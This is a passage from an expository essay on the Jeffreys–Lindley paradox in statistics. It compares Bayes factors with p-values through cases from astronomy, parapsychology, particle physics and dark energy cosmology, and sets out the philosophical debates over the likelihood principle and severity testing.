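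- The prior under the alternative must be proper, and the analyst must fix it before seeing the data. A scale that shrinks as the sample grows breaks the fair game.
- The model must be correct. If births varied more than the binomial model allows, strong evidence against a true null would be more common than the bound permits.
- The bound covers one Bayes factor. An investigator who follows ten outcomes and reports the most striking has more chances to reach k.

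The bound is also weak for small k. It allows up to a third of true nulls to reach odds of 3 to 1 against them, and gives no protection to someone who rejects whenever B01 falls below 1. In the coin example, B01 falls to 0.75 after two tosses for half of all fair coins.

Lindley noted that the stopping rule does not change the Bayes factor. If the investigator stopped on seeing the result instead of planning the sample size, this can only multiply the likelihood of the data under both hypotheses by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. This requires that the decision to stop depended only on data included in the analysis.

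*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* compares these methods with e-values, which include 1/B01 for a point null and have the same guarantee. For an alpha of 5%, the paper gives a constant e-value cut-off for z of √(2 ln 20), or 2.45. This cut-off works only at a single planned sample size, because z eventually crosses any constant if sampling continues. With the unit-information prior, a Bayes factor of 20 to 1 against the null requires a z of 3.27 at 100 observations, 3.90 at 10,000 and 4.45 at a million.

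Protecting against repeated checking therefore means that a real effect takes more observations to detect. For Pearson's departure of 0.4 standard deviations, the expected z passes 1.96 at 24 observations but does not reach the value needed for odds of 20 to 1 against the null until about 65.

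## Published results on which the two tests disagreed

In 1937 Jeffreys knew of only one real conflict between the two tests. Later writers have added a few more, mainly from physics and parapsychology. In these cases the Bayes factor tends to favour the null only when the prior is very wide, and a flaw in the measurements can matter more than the choice of test.

### The orbit of Venus

Jeffreys's case concerned the node of Venus's orbit, the point where the orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The node drifts slowly over the centuries, and astronomers had calculated from 12,319 observations that it was drifting faster than Einstein's law of gravitation predicts. The excess was 3.5 standard errors, which Jeffreys converted to a p-value of 0.0004. Wagenmakers and Ly report that his Bayes factor nevertheless favoured the hypothesis of no excess by about 6 to 1.

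Jeffreys's usual formula for the Bayes factor, √(2n/π) × exp(−z²/2), gives a different figure. With 12,319 observations and a z of 3.5, it gives 0.19, which is evidence of 5 to 1 for a real excess. The unit-information prior gives 0.24. The break-even z is about 3 under either prior, so both tests reject the null at a z of 3.5.

Wagenmakers and Ly give the factor of 6 without the prior behind it, but the prior's width can be worked out from Jeffreys's more general formula, which matches Bartlett's correction of Lindley's. If the excess was equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, B01 at a z of 3.5 reaches 1 when the range is about 1,150 standard errors long and 6 when it is about 6,900. If Jeffreys used this formula with a range centred on zero, he allowed for excesses up to about 1,000 times as large as the observed one. Astronomers had tracked Venus closely for a long time and probably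 would not have taken such large errors in its predicted motion seriously, so the best-known early example of the paradox depends on an unusually wide prior.

Jeffreys asked Fisher about the case in 1937. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had dismissed the excess as chance because it was one of 15 similar quantities. Jeffreys calculated a probability of 0.006 that at least one of 15 would deviate that far, and added that the other 14 varied about as much as chance predicts. He asked whether any statistician had ever accepted a deviation beyond the 1% limit as random. Fisher replied that he was inclined to trust Eddington on an astronomical point, but that 0.006 was "amply small enough to claim significance" if anyone had a theory that required the deviation.

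Fisher's answer makes the conclusion depend on whether a credible explanation exists, which the p-value does not measure. Jeffreys was also cautious, telling Fisher that his own test left "not much to spare" and that the situation would change "if some specific systematic error was before the House".

Radar and spacecraft tracking of the planets have since confirmed Einstein's law far more precisely, so a real excess of that size is no longer credible. The null hypothesis was correct about gravitation, but the tracking data do not show whether chance or a flaw in the old observations produced the excess.

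### Random events and telepathy

A much larger data set came from Princeton, where the engineer Robert Jahn and his colleagues asked volunteers to influence an electronic random-event generator by thought alone. The data, also used in Wijayatunga's example, cover 104,490,000 trials with a success rate of 0.500177, or about 18,500 more successes than expected by chance. The standard error is 0.0000489, so z is 3.62 and the p-value is 0.0003. In 1990 the astronomer William Jefferys (not Harold Jeffreys) published a Bayesian analysis that favoured chance by 12 to 1.

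*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* takes the example from the philosopher Jan Sprenger and prints the p-value as 0.003, ten times too large. This does not match the Bayes factor of 12 printed beside it. With this many trials and a uniform prior, a z of 3.62 gives a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of chance, while a p-value of 0.003 would give about 100.

The uniform prior puts 98% of its probability on success rates below 49% or above 51%. Someone who takes mental influence seriously might expect a much smaller effect, and with a prior concentrated on such small effects, the Bayes factor favors the alternative hypothesis instead of the null.

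| Prior if the rate is not 0.5 | B01 |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 12 |
| Normal around 0.5, tau of 10 percentage points | 2.9 |
| Normal around 0.5, tau of 1 point | 0.29 |
| Normal around 0.5, tau of 0.1 points | 0.030 |
| Normal around 0.5, tau of 0.017 points | 0.0086 |

The break-even tau is 3.4 points. The last row uses the normal prior most favourable to the alternative, which gives a Bayes factor of 117 to 1 against exact chance. The choice of prior matters far more here than in the births example, where no normal prior centred on the null could give more than 3.5 to 1 against the null. The prior odds matter too. A sceptic who began at a million to one against mental influence would still be at more than 8,000 to 1 against it after a Bayes factor of 117.

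New data are a better test than further analysis of the old data. If the success rate really were 0.500177, a second experiment of the same size would have an expected z of 3.6. In 2000, Jahn's laboratory and two German laboratories reported a smaller joint replication, which failed to reproduce the main effect at close to its earlier size.

By contrast, the two tests agreed on the telepathy data that Lindley used. Mrs Stewart's success rate was about 26 standard errors above chance, and no reasonable prior could make the Bayes factor favour chance. But the experimenter, Samuel Soal, proved unreliable. In 1978 Betty Markwick found evidence that someone had manipulated his records of another subject, Basil Shackleton, by inserting extra hits. This leaves little reason to trust the Stewart records, though it does not prove that they were false. Both tests rely on the records being accurate,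 so they can agree even when the data are fraudulent.

### When neither hypothesis is right

Jeffreys warned that when the two tests disagree, both hypotheses may be wrong. Cousins quotes his advice that when they disagree on a large sample, "internal correlation should be suspected and tested".

The Princeton data show why such a result is suspicious. If the true rate is exactly 0.5, the probability of a success rate at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one is 0.0003. If the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of a success rate at least as close to 0.5 as the observed one is 0.00035. The result is surprising under both hypotheses, and the Bayes factor of 12 means only that the data are 12 times as probable under the first as under the second.

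A third hypothesis is that mental influence does not exist but the equipment or the record-keeping has a small bias, typically of 0.017 percentage points. This is the same distribution as in the last row of the table. It makes the data 117 times as probable as exact chance does, and about 1,400 times as probable as the uniform prior does. These ratios overstate the support for the third hypothesis, because the typical size of the bias was taken from the data. A tiny mental influence would fit equally well, since it predicts the same counts. Only evidence about the experiment itself, such as control runs with nobody trying to influence the device, can distinguish bias from mental influence.

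Correlation between observations makes the calculated standard error too small without biasing the estimate, as the extra variation in real birth counts does. Suppose the Venus observations came in runs of 100, perhaps because one observer or instrument made each run, and errors within a run had a correlation of only 0.022. The true standard error would then be 1.8 times the calculated one, and z would fall from 3.5 to 1.96. With the prior range that gives a B01 of 6, this correction would raise B01 to about 225. Both results would move towards the null, and the significance test would only just reject it.

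In a large sample, a bias is more dangerous than a correlation. The z that a bias produces keeps growing with the sample, while the effect of a fixed correlation within runs of fixed length does not. An analyst with a significant result from a very large sample should therefore estimate the largest plausible bias and compare it with the observed departure. For the Princeton data, this means asking whether every part of the experiment was accurate to better than two parts in 10,000.

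### Particle physics and the five-sigma rule

This kind of check is routine in particle physics, where the usual null is the Standard Model, the current theory of the known particles and forces. Physicists expect it to be incomplete, but they expect any better theory to agree with it in the conditions already tested, much as Einstein's mechanics agrees with Newton's at low speeds. Cousins argues that this null can therefore hold to far greater precision than that of any measurement.

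One of his examples is a search in the 1980s for a rare decay of the long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle, into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model did not allow this decay at any rate the experiment could detect. In terms of the three widths that produce the paradox:

- The null allowed a probability of up to about 10⁻¹⁷ per decay, from a known but undetectable process.
- The planned standard error was about 10⁻¹².
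- Cousins put the prior scale at about 10⁻⁸, since earlier experiments had ruled out anything higher.

The prior scale was therefore about 10,000 times the standard error. By the approximate formula, a z of 4 would give a B01 of 3.4, which favours the null. Cousins's own prior probability for a new force was about 1%, so even at a z of 5 the null would still have a posterior probability of roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the shape of the prior under the alternative. The first version of the experiment reached a standard error of about 10⁻¹¹ and found no evidence of the decay, so no such conflict arose.

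The search for proton decay is similar. Cousins puts the standard error at about 10⁻³² decays per proton per year and the initial prior scale at perhaps 10⁻²⁸. The Standard Model's predicted decay rate contains a factor of about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, so for practical purposes the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly zero.

Asking whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice might settle the case of the births, but it cannot settle these cases. A force carried by a very heavy particle produces very rare decays, so a tiny effect can be evidence of a major discovery. A kaon decay rate of 10⁻¹¹ would have pointed to a new particle about 1,000 times as heavy as the Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak nuclear force.

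Cousins finds no good general rule for choosing tau, and he calls his own values for proton decay rather arbitrary. Physicists often think in powers of ten and may consider an experiment worthwhile if it extends the search tenfold, but he doubts that this amounts to a prior that treats every power of ten as equally likely. The unit-information prior does not help either. The standard error of such an experiment depends on both the events of interest and many sets of calibration data, so it is unclear what would count as one observation.

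In practice, physicists publish an estimate, an interval and a p-value, which they convert to a number of standard errors, or "sigma". They customarily require five sigma to claim a discovery. The test is usually one-sided, so five sigma corresponds to a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

The 5σ rule began as a response to false discoveries in particle physics rather than to Lindley's paradox. Cousins traces it to the 1960s, when physicists searched large numbers of histograms for bumps that might be new particles. They looked in so many places that they found many chance bumps, which later experiments could not confirm. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley compared its histograms with simulated ones that contained no new particles. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how many chances there were for a false bump and advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". The high threshold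 also gave some protection against errors in modelling the detector, which had caused other false discoveries.

Cousins complains that some physicists now apply five sigma even after correcting for the number of places searched, or when there was only one place to look. He thinks experienced physicists also consider how plausible the claim was beforehand and how serious a mistake would be. A fixed rule leaves out both considerations, but it makes conflicts with the Bayes factor rare, because few priors are wide enough to make the Bayes factor favor the null when z is 5.

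### Why the Higgs discovery was not in dispute

On 4 July 2012 two experiments at the CERN laboratory, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, each with a significance of about five sigma. The search had an unusual null hypothesis, the Standard Model without the Higgs boson, although the theory needs that particle to give sensible predictions. Cousins grants that this null was somewhat plausible, since an unknown process might have taken the particle's place, but few physicists had as much faith in it as in the full Standard Model.

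The alternative was also much more specific than in the kaon search, because the theory predicted the signal's strength for any given mass. If a signal has the predicted strength and a z of 5, its standard error is a fifth of that strength. A normal prior with a scale equal to the predicted strength then gives a B01 of about 1/33,000 for a known mass. The mass was not known in advance, which weakens the evidence against the null, but the evidence still favors the alternative.

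Fowlie (2019) checked this in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches*, using a simplified model of the ATLAS data on pairs of photons. He allowed the particle's mass to be anywhere from 100 to 160 GeV (a unit of energy and mass) and the signal to be from a hundredth to a hundred times the predicted strength. Both the p-value and the posterior probability of "no new particle" were extremely close to zero. The two experiments also found similar rates in independent data, so an error in one detector was an unlikely explanation.

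In 2015 both experiments saw a bump at 750 GeV, also in pairs of photons, that suggested a possible new particle. For the ATLAS data, Fowlie reports a p-value of about 0.02 after correction for the range of masses searched, and a posterior probability of about 0.2 for the null hypothesis, starting from even prior odds. The bump disappeared when the experiments collected more data. The posterior probability still favored a new particle by about 4 to 1, so the two tests did not reach opposite conclusions. But 4 to 1 is weak evidence for a particle that no established theory had predicted, and someone who read only the p-value could easily have been more confident.

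### Evolving dark energy

The most important current dispute is about dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. In the standard cosmological model, its density is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) tests this by mapping galaxies and measuring a characteristic distance between them at different times in cosmic history. In 2025 the DESI collaboration reported that its second data release, combined with other observations, favoured a model in which that density changes, with a significance of up to 4.2 sigma.

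The changing model has two extra parameters. One, w₀, is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density today, and the other, wₐ, describes how that ratio has changed. The null hypothesis is that w₀ is exactly −1 and wₐ is exactly 0.

Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations of data. They released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Their prior is uniform over the ranges that the DESI collaboration used, with w₀ between −3 and 1 and wₐ between −3 and 2. The table converts their results to B01, so values above 1 favour constant dark energy. CMB is the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and the other names are catalogues of supernovae (exploding stars).

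| Data combined with DESI | DESI's significance for changing dark energy | B01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 sigma | 4.3 |
| CMB | 3.1 sigma | 1.8 |
| Pantheon+ | 1.7 sigma | 16 |
| Union3 | 2.7 sigma | 0.78 |
| DES-SN5YR | 3.3 sigma | 0.21 |
| CMB and Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 5.5 |
| CMB and Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 0.25 |
| CMB and DES-SN5YR | 4.2 sigma | 0.036 |
| CMB and DES-Dovekie | – | 1.3 |

The two tests disagree in two rows, DESI with the CMB and DESI with both the CMB and Pantheon+. In each, a significance test at the 5% level rejects constant dark energy, while the Bayes factor favours it. In the 4.2-sigma row, both tests favour dark energy that changes over time, with a Bayes factor of 28 to 1.

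Ong and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox in a companion paper of March 2026, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*. For the combined DESI and CMB data, the best-fitting version of the changing model makes the data about 500 times as probable as the constant model does. Averaging over the prior reduces this support by a factor of about 900, which turns odds of 500 to 1 for the changing model into 1.8 to 1 against it.

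The companion paper also checks whether the frequentist significance was miscalculated. Ong and colleagues simulated a million DESI-only data sets with constant dark energy. The p-value was 0.066, compared with 0.093 from the standard approximation, so the true significance was slightly higher than the published one. The same check required too much computation for the combinations that include the CMB.

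A B01 of 1.8 is too close to 1 to favor either model clearly. A separate Bayesian analysis by Hergt and colleagues let w₀ range only from −2 to 0, half the width, and that change alone would lower the B01 for DESI and the CMB to about 0.9. Ong and colleagues regard the sensitivity to the prior as a useful safeguard against false discoveries. But the safeguard depends on realistic prior ranges, and ranges that work well for estimating w₀ and wₐ are not necessarily a realistic forecast of how far dark energy might depart from a constant. For DESI with the CMB, the Bayesian analysis shows that 3.1 sigma is much weaker evidence than it sounds, but it doesn't show that dark energy is constant.

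The 4.2-sigma result has a more concrete weakness. Ong and colleagues found that, if dark energy is constant, DESI and the DES-SN5YR supernovae disagree by 2.95 sigma. That is just above 2.88 sigma, the threshold at which one false alarm would be expected among the 248 combinations of models and data the team examined. The model with changing dark energy gained support largely because its extra parameters could fit the disagreement.

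When Ong and colleagues replaced DES-SN5YR with DES-Dovekie, a recalibrated version of the same supernova data, the disagreement with DESI fell to 1.96 sigma. For DESI, the CMB and these supernovae together, B01 rose from 0.036 to 1.3, and the evidence for changing dark energy disappeared. The calibration problem is the kind of third explanation that Jeffreys had in mind, although here it undermined a result on which the two methods agreed. Hergt and colleagues, using different software and priors, also traced the preference for changing dark energy to the DES-SN5YR supernovae.

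Recalibrating supernovae cannot explain the 3.1 sigma result from DESI and the CMB, because that combination uses no supernova data. If the result reflects a real departure from the null hypothesis, z should grow and B01 should fall as the data become more precise. Between DESI's first and second data releases, B01 for this combination rose from 1.5 to 1.8, a change within the numerical uncertainty of the calculation.

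## Whether the paradox shows a flaw in either framework

Statisticians who agree on every calculation still disagree about which method, if either, the paradox discredits. Some blame the p-value and others the Bayes factor. Some Bayesians keep prior and posterior probabilities but refuse to test hypotheses with Bayes factors. Other statisticians see no conflict, because the p-value and the Bayes factor measure different things.

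### Equal p-values and equal evidence

Lindley blamed the significance test. He was a committed Bayesian, and *Dennis Lindley's Second Paradox* quotes his 1975 remark that "the only good statistics is Bayesian statistics". In his 1957 paper, he compared measuring conviction with measuring length. A yard of cloth stays the same length from one day to the next, and a significance level would have to be just as constant to measure doubt about the null. It isn't, because a result at the 5% level can lower the probability of the null in a small sample and raise it in a large one.

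This argument takes probability as the standard. Lindley defended that choice with a theorem by Leonard Savage, who had shown that anyone whose decisions satisfy a few mild rules of rationality must act as if they had a prior distribution. Lindley thought that a statistical method need not mention a prior, but should not grossly contradict the existence of one. Using the 5% level at every sample size contradicts the existence of a prior, unless false rejections matter less as samples grow. A critic can still reject Savage's rules, or deny that rules for personal decisions also apply to scientific evidence.

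George Barnard suggested to Lindley a version of the paradox that uses no prior probabilities. If z stays fixed as the sample grows, the probability density at the estimate under the null rises, while the tail area stays the same. Lindley therefore thought Fisher's argument that either a rare event has occurred or the null is false was unsound. However, the density under other parameter values close to the estimate rises at the same rate. At a z of 1.96, the best-fitting value makes the data 6.8 times as probable as the null does, whatever the sample size. Barnard's version therefore shows no support for the null until someone specifies an alternative, and Lindley acknowledged that it left alternatives out.

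Cornfield's weighted sum of the two error rates gives a counterexample to the α-postulate, which holds that results at the same significance level provide equal evidence. In Pearson's example, the only possible effect is 0.4 standard deviations. An investigator who weights both errors equally is undecided at a p-value of 18% with 25 observations and 0.004% with 400. The p-values differ by a factor of several thousand, even though both results leave the investigator equally undecided.

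Good's example of a bag of ten balls shows the same thing, and it has so few possible hypotheses that nobody has to choose a prior. The table compares the 19,000 draws with two smaller samples. In all three samples, the p-value is near 0.006 and the closest alternative to the null hypothesis of five white balls is six.

| White balls drawn | Share | Bag that makes the count more probable |
|---|---|---|
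| 120 of 200 | 60% | Six white, by 56 to 1 |
| 429 of 780 | 55% | Five white, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 9,690 of 19,000 | 51% | Five white, by about 10¹³⁵ to 1 |

Anyone who measures evidence by the p-value has to call these three results equally damaging to the null.

Using the likelihood ratio of six white balls to five as the test statistic does not by itself answer Good. The ratio rises with the number of white balls drawn, so it ranks the possible samples in the same order as the count and has the same tail area. It helps only if the investigator acts on the value of the ratio rather than on its tail area. With 19,000 draws, a rule that chooses six white balls over five when the share of white draws exceeds 55% is wrong less than once in 10⁴⁰ samples, whichever hypothesis is true, and it retains the null here.

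Another answer is to treat the significance level only as a rate of false rejections, as Neyman and Pearson did. Good's example is consistent with that rate. But a reader who accepts this answer can no longer use the p-value to measure how strongly a particular sample counts against the null, which is what most readers want from it.

Critics of the Bayes factor also deny that equal p-values mean equal evidence. Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argues that a small p-value from an insensitive test is better evidence for a given departure than the same p-value from a very sensitive one. He and Lindley therefore agree that a p-value is not enough on its own, but Lindley adds a prior under the alternative, while Spanos adds the test's capacity to detect departures of different sizes.

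### The likelihood principle

The choice between an area and a height depends on whether one accepts the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the evidence the data provide about the parameter. Two results whose likelihoods are proportional at every parameter value therefore carry the same evidence. Bayes factors with fixed priors obey this principle. P-values violate it, because they also depend on results that could have occurred but did not. Jeffreys objected that a significance test may reject a true hypothesis because "it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

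Suppose a coin gives 15 heads and 5 tails, and the last toss is a tail. If the plan was to toss it 20 times, the one-sided p-value is 0.021. If the plan was to keep tossing until the fifth tail, the p-value is 0.0096, because different results now count as more extreme. Under both plans the likelihood is proportional to θ¹⁵(1 − θ)⁵, where θ is the chance of heads, so the uniform prior gives a B01 of 0.31 either way.

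The statistician Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that the likelihood principle follows from premises that frequentists accept. The philosopher Mayo (2025) calls this argument unsound in *Severe Testing*. She holds that evidence also depends on how a method would have behaved with other data. According to Mayo, Birnbaum and Barnard both later gave up on judging hypotheses by likelihood ratios alone. Barnard pointed out in 1972 that the rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did" always fits the data perfectly.

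In one of Mayo's examples, a clinical trial finds no overall benefit, and the researcher then searches the patients by age, sex and medical condition until the treatment seems to help some subgroup. The Bayes factor for that subgroup is the same whether the researcher chose it in advance or found it by searching. A Bayesian can give the discovered hypothesis a low prior probability. Mayo replies that the problem is that the search made the test less able to expose a spurious benefit, not how believable the benefit is.

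She is right that the Bayes factor does not adjust for the search, but how often the search produces a false positive depends on how strict the threshold is. With 100 observations and a unit-information prior, odds of 20 to 1 against the null require a z of 3.27. A test of one true null reaches this about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent tests of true nulls does so about 2% of the time. At the 5% significance level, at least one of the 20 is significant 64% of the time.

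Mayo also argues that a researcher who keeps sampling can always obtain strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null. This is correct if the alternative is always the best-fitting value. But if the analyst fixes a point null and a proper prior in advance, the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 against a true null is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. Unreported searching therefore supports Mayo's position better than optional stopping does.

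### The case against the Bayes factor

In 1982 Shafer argued that the paradox shows a flaw in the Bayesian analysis. Analysts usually choose a diffuse prior because they know little about the size of the effect. But such a prior gives small effects very little probability, so it acts in the Bayes factor like strong evidence that the effect is not small. Shafer preferred a theory of belief functions, which lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted instead of spreading all of it over the possible values.

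In an example that the statistician Mervyn Stone published in 1997, a theory in particle physics predicts that exactly 20% of collisions will be of type A, and an experiment records 106,298 of them in 527,135 collisions. The expected number is 105,427 and the standard deviation is 290, so the excess of 871 gives a z of 3.00 and a p-value of 0.0027. But with a uniform prior under the alternative, the Bayes factor B01 is 8.1 in favour of the theory.

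Spanos calculates that only rates between about 0.1996 and 0.2037 make this count more probable than it is on average under the uniform prior, which gives that range 0.4% of its probability. If the analyst uses a normal prior centred on 0.2 with a tau of 0.01, B01 falls to 0.2, or 5 to 1 against the theory. Stone thought a Bayesian who withdrew the uniform prior on seeing the conflict would be admitting that it never had a firm basis. This criticism applies to any analyst who adopts a uniform prior out of habit, but not to one who had reasons for the prior's scale before seeing the data.

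Spanos uses Stone's counts to make a broader attack, which he first published in 2013. He describes two fallacies:

- The fallacy of rejection is to treat evidence against the null as evidence for a particular alternative. It is most tempting when the sample is large, because a powerful test detects even trivial departures.
- The fallacy of acceptance is to treat a lack of evidence against the null as evidence for it. It is most tempting when the sample is small and the test has little power.

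Spanos argues that treating a B01 of 8 as support for 0.2 is an example of the fallacy of acceptance. The count is 89 times as probable under the observed rate, 0.20165, as under 0.2, and every other rate between 0.2 and about 0.2033 also fits the data better than 0.2. He concludes that the data do not favour 0.2 over the alternatives.

In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert replies that 0.2 came from the theory before the experiment, whereas the other rates were picked afterwards from the data. The best-fitting value is almost never the true one, so Spanos's argument would count against every null, including the true ones. Robert is right about this, but Spanos's warning does apply to a careless reading of the Bayes factor. A B01 of 8 compares 0.2 with an average over all rates from 0 to 1, so it does not show that 0.2 has more support than 0.201.

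Spanos also claims that the posterior probability of the null approaches 1 whether or not the null is true. This happens only if z stays fixed as the sample grows, and z does not stay fixed when the null is false.

Mayo says that Bayes factor tests can find evidence for a point null only because they give it a high prior probability, but the Bayes factor does not depend on that probability. In *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, Sprenger (2013) answers the suspicion that an unrealistically high prior for the null causes the paradox by pointing out that the conflict persists in the Bayes factor alone. The support for the null comes from the spread of the parameter's prior under the alternative.

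### Severity

Mayo and Spanos propose to keep the significance test and supplement it with a calculation of severity once the data are in. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data, and if the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less had the claim been false. When the estimate is above the null value, the claims of interest have the form "the true rate is above θ₁". The severity of such a claim is

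the probability of a result no higher than the observed one, if the true rate is exactly θ₁

If the claim is false, the true rate is θ₁ or lower. The calculation uses θ₁ itself because a lower rate would make a low result even more probable.

Take the claim that the rate of type A collisions is above 0.202. If the true rate were exactly 0.202, the standard error would be 0.00055, and the observed rate of 0.20165 would lie 0.63 standard errors below it. A result that low or lower has a probability of 0.26, so the severity of the claim is only 0.26. Spanos gives severities for a series of claims:

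| Claim about the true rate | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 0.2000 | 0.999 |
| Above 0.2008 | 0.939 |
| Above 0.20095 | 0.900 |
| Above 0.2015 | 0.609 |
| Above 0.20165, the observed rate | 0.500 |
| Above 0.2020 | 0.264 |
| Above 0.2030 | 0.007 |

If we require a severity of 0.9, the data warrant the claim that the rate exceeds 0.2 by at least 0.00095, but no larger minimum excess. Physicists would have to judge whether such a small excess matters. Observing 32 successes in 100 trials would also give a z of 3, but would warrant the claim that the rate exceeds 0.2 by at least about 0.06. Assessing severity therefore guards against the fallacy of rejection, because it shows how much smaller the supported departure is when the same p-value comes from a larger sample.

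However, severity does not settle Lindley's case. The severity of the bare claim that the rate is above 0.2 is one minus the one-sided p-value, so at a z of 3 it is 0.999 at every sample size. With even prior odds and the uniform prior, the same claim has a posterior probability of only 11%. Severity also can never favour an exact value because, as Mayo explains, these tests support inequalities and not points. Someone who thinks the theory's 0.2 may be exactly right still faces the original disagreement.

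Robert objects in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that severity requires the user to choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and to decide which departures from the null matter. He considers the threshold no less arbitrary than a significance level, and he argues that deciding which departures matter implies a judgement about consequences that Spanos does not acknowledge. He also complains that Spanos chose a significance level of 0.003 for data with a p-value of 0.0027, and that Spanos turned a two-sided question into a one-sided one after seeing the direction of the result.

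Severity requires a threshold, but this is a minor difficulty, since an investigator can publish a table of severities and let readers apply their own threshold. It is a more serious difficulty that someone must decide which departures from the null matter, but other methods have it too. A Bayesian who tests an exact null has to say how large a departure to expect, and an equivalence test needs a margin. Severity at least keeps this judgement separate from the calculation.

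Robert notes that severity, as a function of θ₁, looks most natural as a Bayesian quantity. For a normal mean, the severity of the claim that the mean is above θ₁ equals that claim's posterior probability under a flat prior with no point mass on the null. Mayo rejects this reading because severity is meant to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. The two quantities are still numerically equal, so in Lindley's setting, Mayo and Spanos's numbers differ from his because he gives the exact null a probability of its own.

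In 2023 the philosophers van Dongen and Sprenger, with the psychologist Wagenmakers, proposed a Bayesian form of severity. They count data as evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor in its favour is high enough and if misleading evidence would be improbable if the competing claim were true. Mayo objects that the competing claim may not cover all the ways in which the first could be false. In an example from van Dongen and his colleagues, one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it gives infinite support to the hypothesis that 90% are white, but it hardly tests that hypothesis against the hypothesis that 30% are white. Mayo's objection is weaker in Lindley's case, where the alternative includes every value except the null.

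### Bayesians who would replace the Bayes factor

Sprenger thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer. In his view, significance tests cannot distinguish a scientifically important effect from a tiny bias in a large sample, and few people hold the belief in an exact value that the Bayes factor requires. He recommends Bernardo's test, which evaluates whether the null is a useful stand-in for the general model rather than whether it is true.

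The test works as follows:

1. The analyst starts from a prior with no lump on the null and calculates the posterior distribution.
2. For each possible true value, the analyst scores the null by the logarithm of the probability it gives to new data, and compares this with the score of the true value.
3. The analyst averages the difference over the posterior, which gives the expected loss from predicting with the null.
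4. The null is rejected if this loss outweighs the advantage of having a simpler model.

For the Princeton random-event data, Sprenger reports an expected loss of 7.24, the natural logarithm of about 1,400. He therefore considers the data incompatible with exact chance, but he thinks a small bias in the generator explains them much better than mental influence does.

That conclusion depends on the cut-off. Sprenger writes that Bernardo's conventional cut-off matches the practice of treating five standard deviations as compelling. By Bernardo's formula for a normal mean, (1 + z²)/2, five standard deviations correspond to a loss of 13. A loss of 7.24 therefore justifies rejecting the null only under a more lenient cut-off, such as the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6).

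The loss of 7.24 is also for predicting a repeat of all 104 million trials. The expected loss for a single trial is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so very little is lost by assuming exact chance for the next thousand. Whether the null is useful therefore depends on how many trials someone wants to predict. Bernardo's test also has a fixed cut-off for z, so Lindley's complaint about using 5% in both small and large samples applies to it too.

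Robert also wants to move away from belief in an exact value. In a comment quoted by Cousins, he and Judith Rousseau begin with "Down with point masses!" and argue that the consequences of a wrong decision matter more than whether the null is exactly true. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert suggests replacing the Bayes factor with other scores for predictions. The logarithm of a Bayes factor is the difference between two logarithmic scores, and an improper prior leaves this difference undefined because the height of the prior is arbitrary. Some other scores, including one by Aapo Hyvärinen, do not depend on this height. Robert admits that the size of a difference in these scores is hard to interpret.

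Hyvärinen's score does not remove the disagreement either. It uses the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the predictive density, so a constant multiplier drops out. If an analyst applies it to a whole normal sample at once, with a flat prior under the alternative, the null has the better score when

z² < 2

The cut-off is therefore z = 1.41 at every sample size, which rejects 16% of true nulls. In this form, Robert's alternative can be used with improper priors, but support for a true null does not grow with the sample size, which Jeffreys wanted it to do.

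Other Bayesians avoid choosing between two hypotheses. Mayo quotes Andrew Gelman's objection that Bayes factors reflect "a discrete view of the world", and a post on his blog, *The marginalization or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2024), treats the paradox as already resolved. Gelman and his colleagues use posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and looks for ways the real data differ. For the London christenings, such a check could show that the yearly share of boys varied too much for a binomial model. It would assess the model's fit rather than answer the disputed question of how probable it is that the chance of a boy is exactly one half.

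A lump of prior probability also complicates estimation. In the title of a paper linked in a comment under the blog post, Paul Gustafson and a co-author warn that a credible interval is not always possible with such a prior. A 90% credible interval contains the parameter with a posterior probability of 90%. For the birth counts, with even prior odds and a uniform prior under the alternative, an exact half has a posterior probability of 95%. An interval therefore has a probability of at least 95% if it includes 0.5 and at most 5% if it doesn't, so no interval has exactly 90%.

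### Two questions and one decision

Cousins describes a "trivial" resolution of the paradox, that frequentist and Bayesian tests calculate different quantities, so their results need not agree. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert likewise sees a difference in purpose between the two approaches, not an error in either. Cousins grants the point but adds that many people still find it unnerving when two "hypothesis tests" of the same data disagree so widely.

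A related view is that the methods suit different states of knowledge. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, distinguishes two analogies that can justify a probability for an unknown quantity:

- In the fiducial analogy, the analyst knows almost nothing about the parameter beforehand. The sampling error, measured in standard errors, has a standard normal distribution before the experiment. The data then give no reason to change that distribution, so it also applies afterwards.
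- In the Bayesian analogy, the analyst treats the parameter as if someone were about to draw it at random from a population of known composition.

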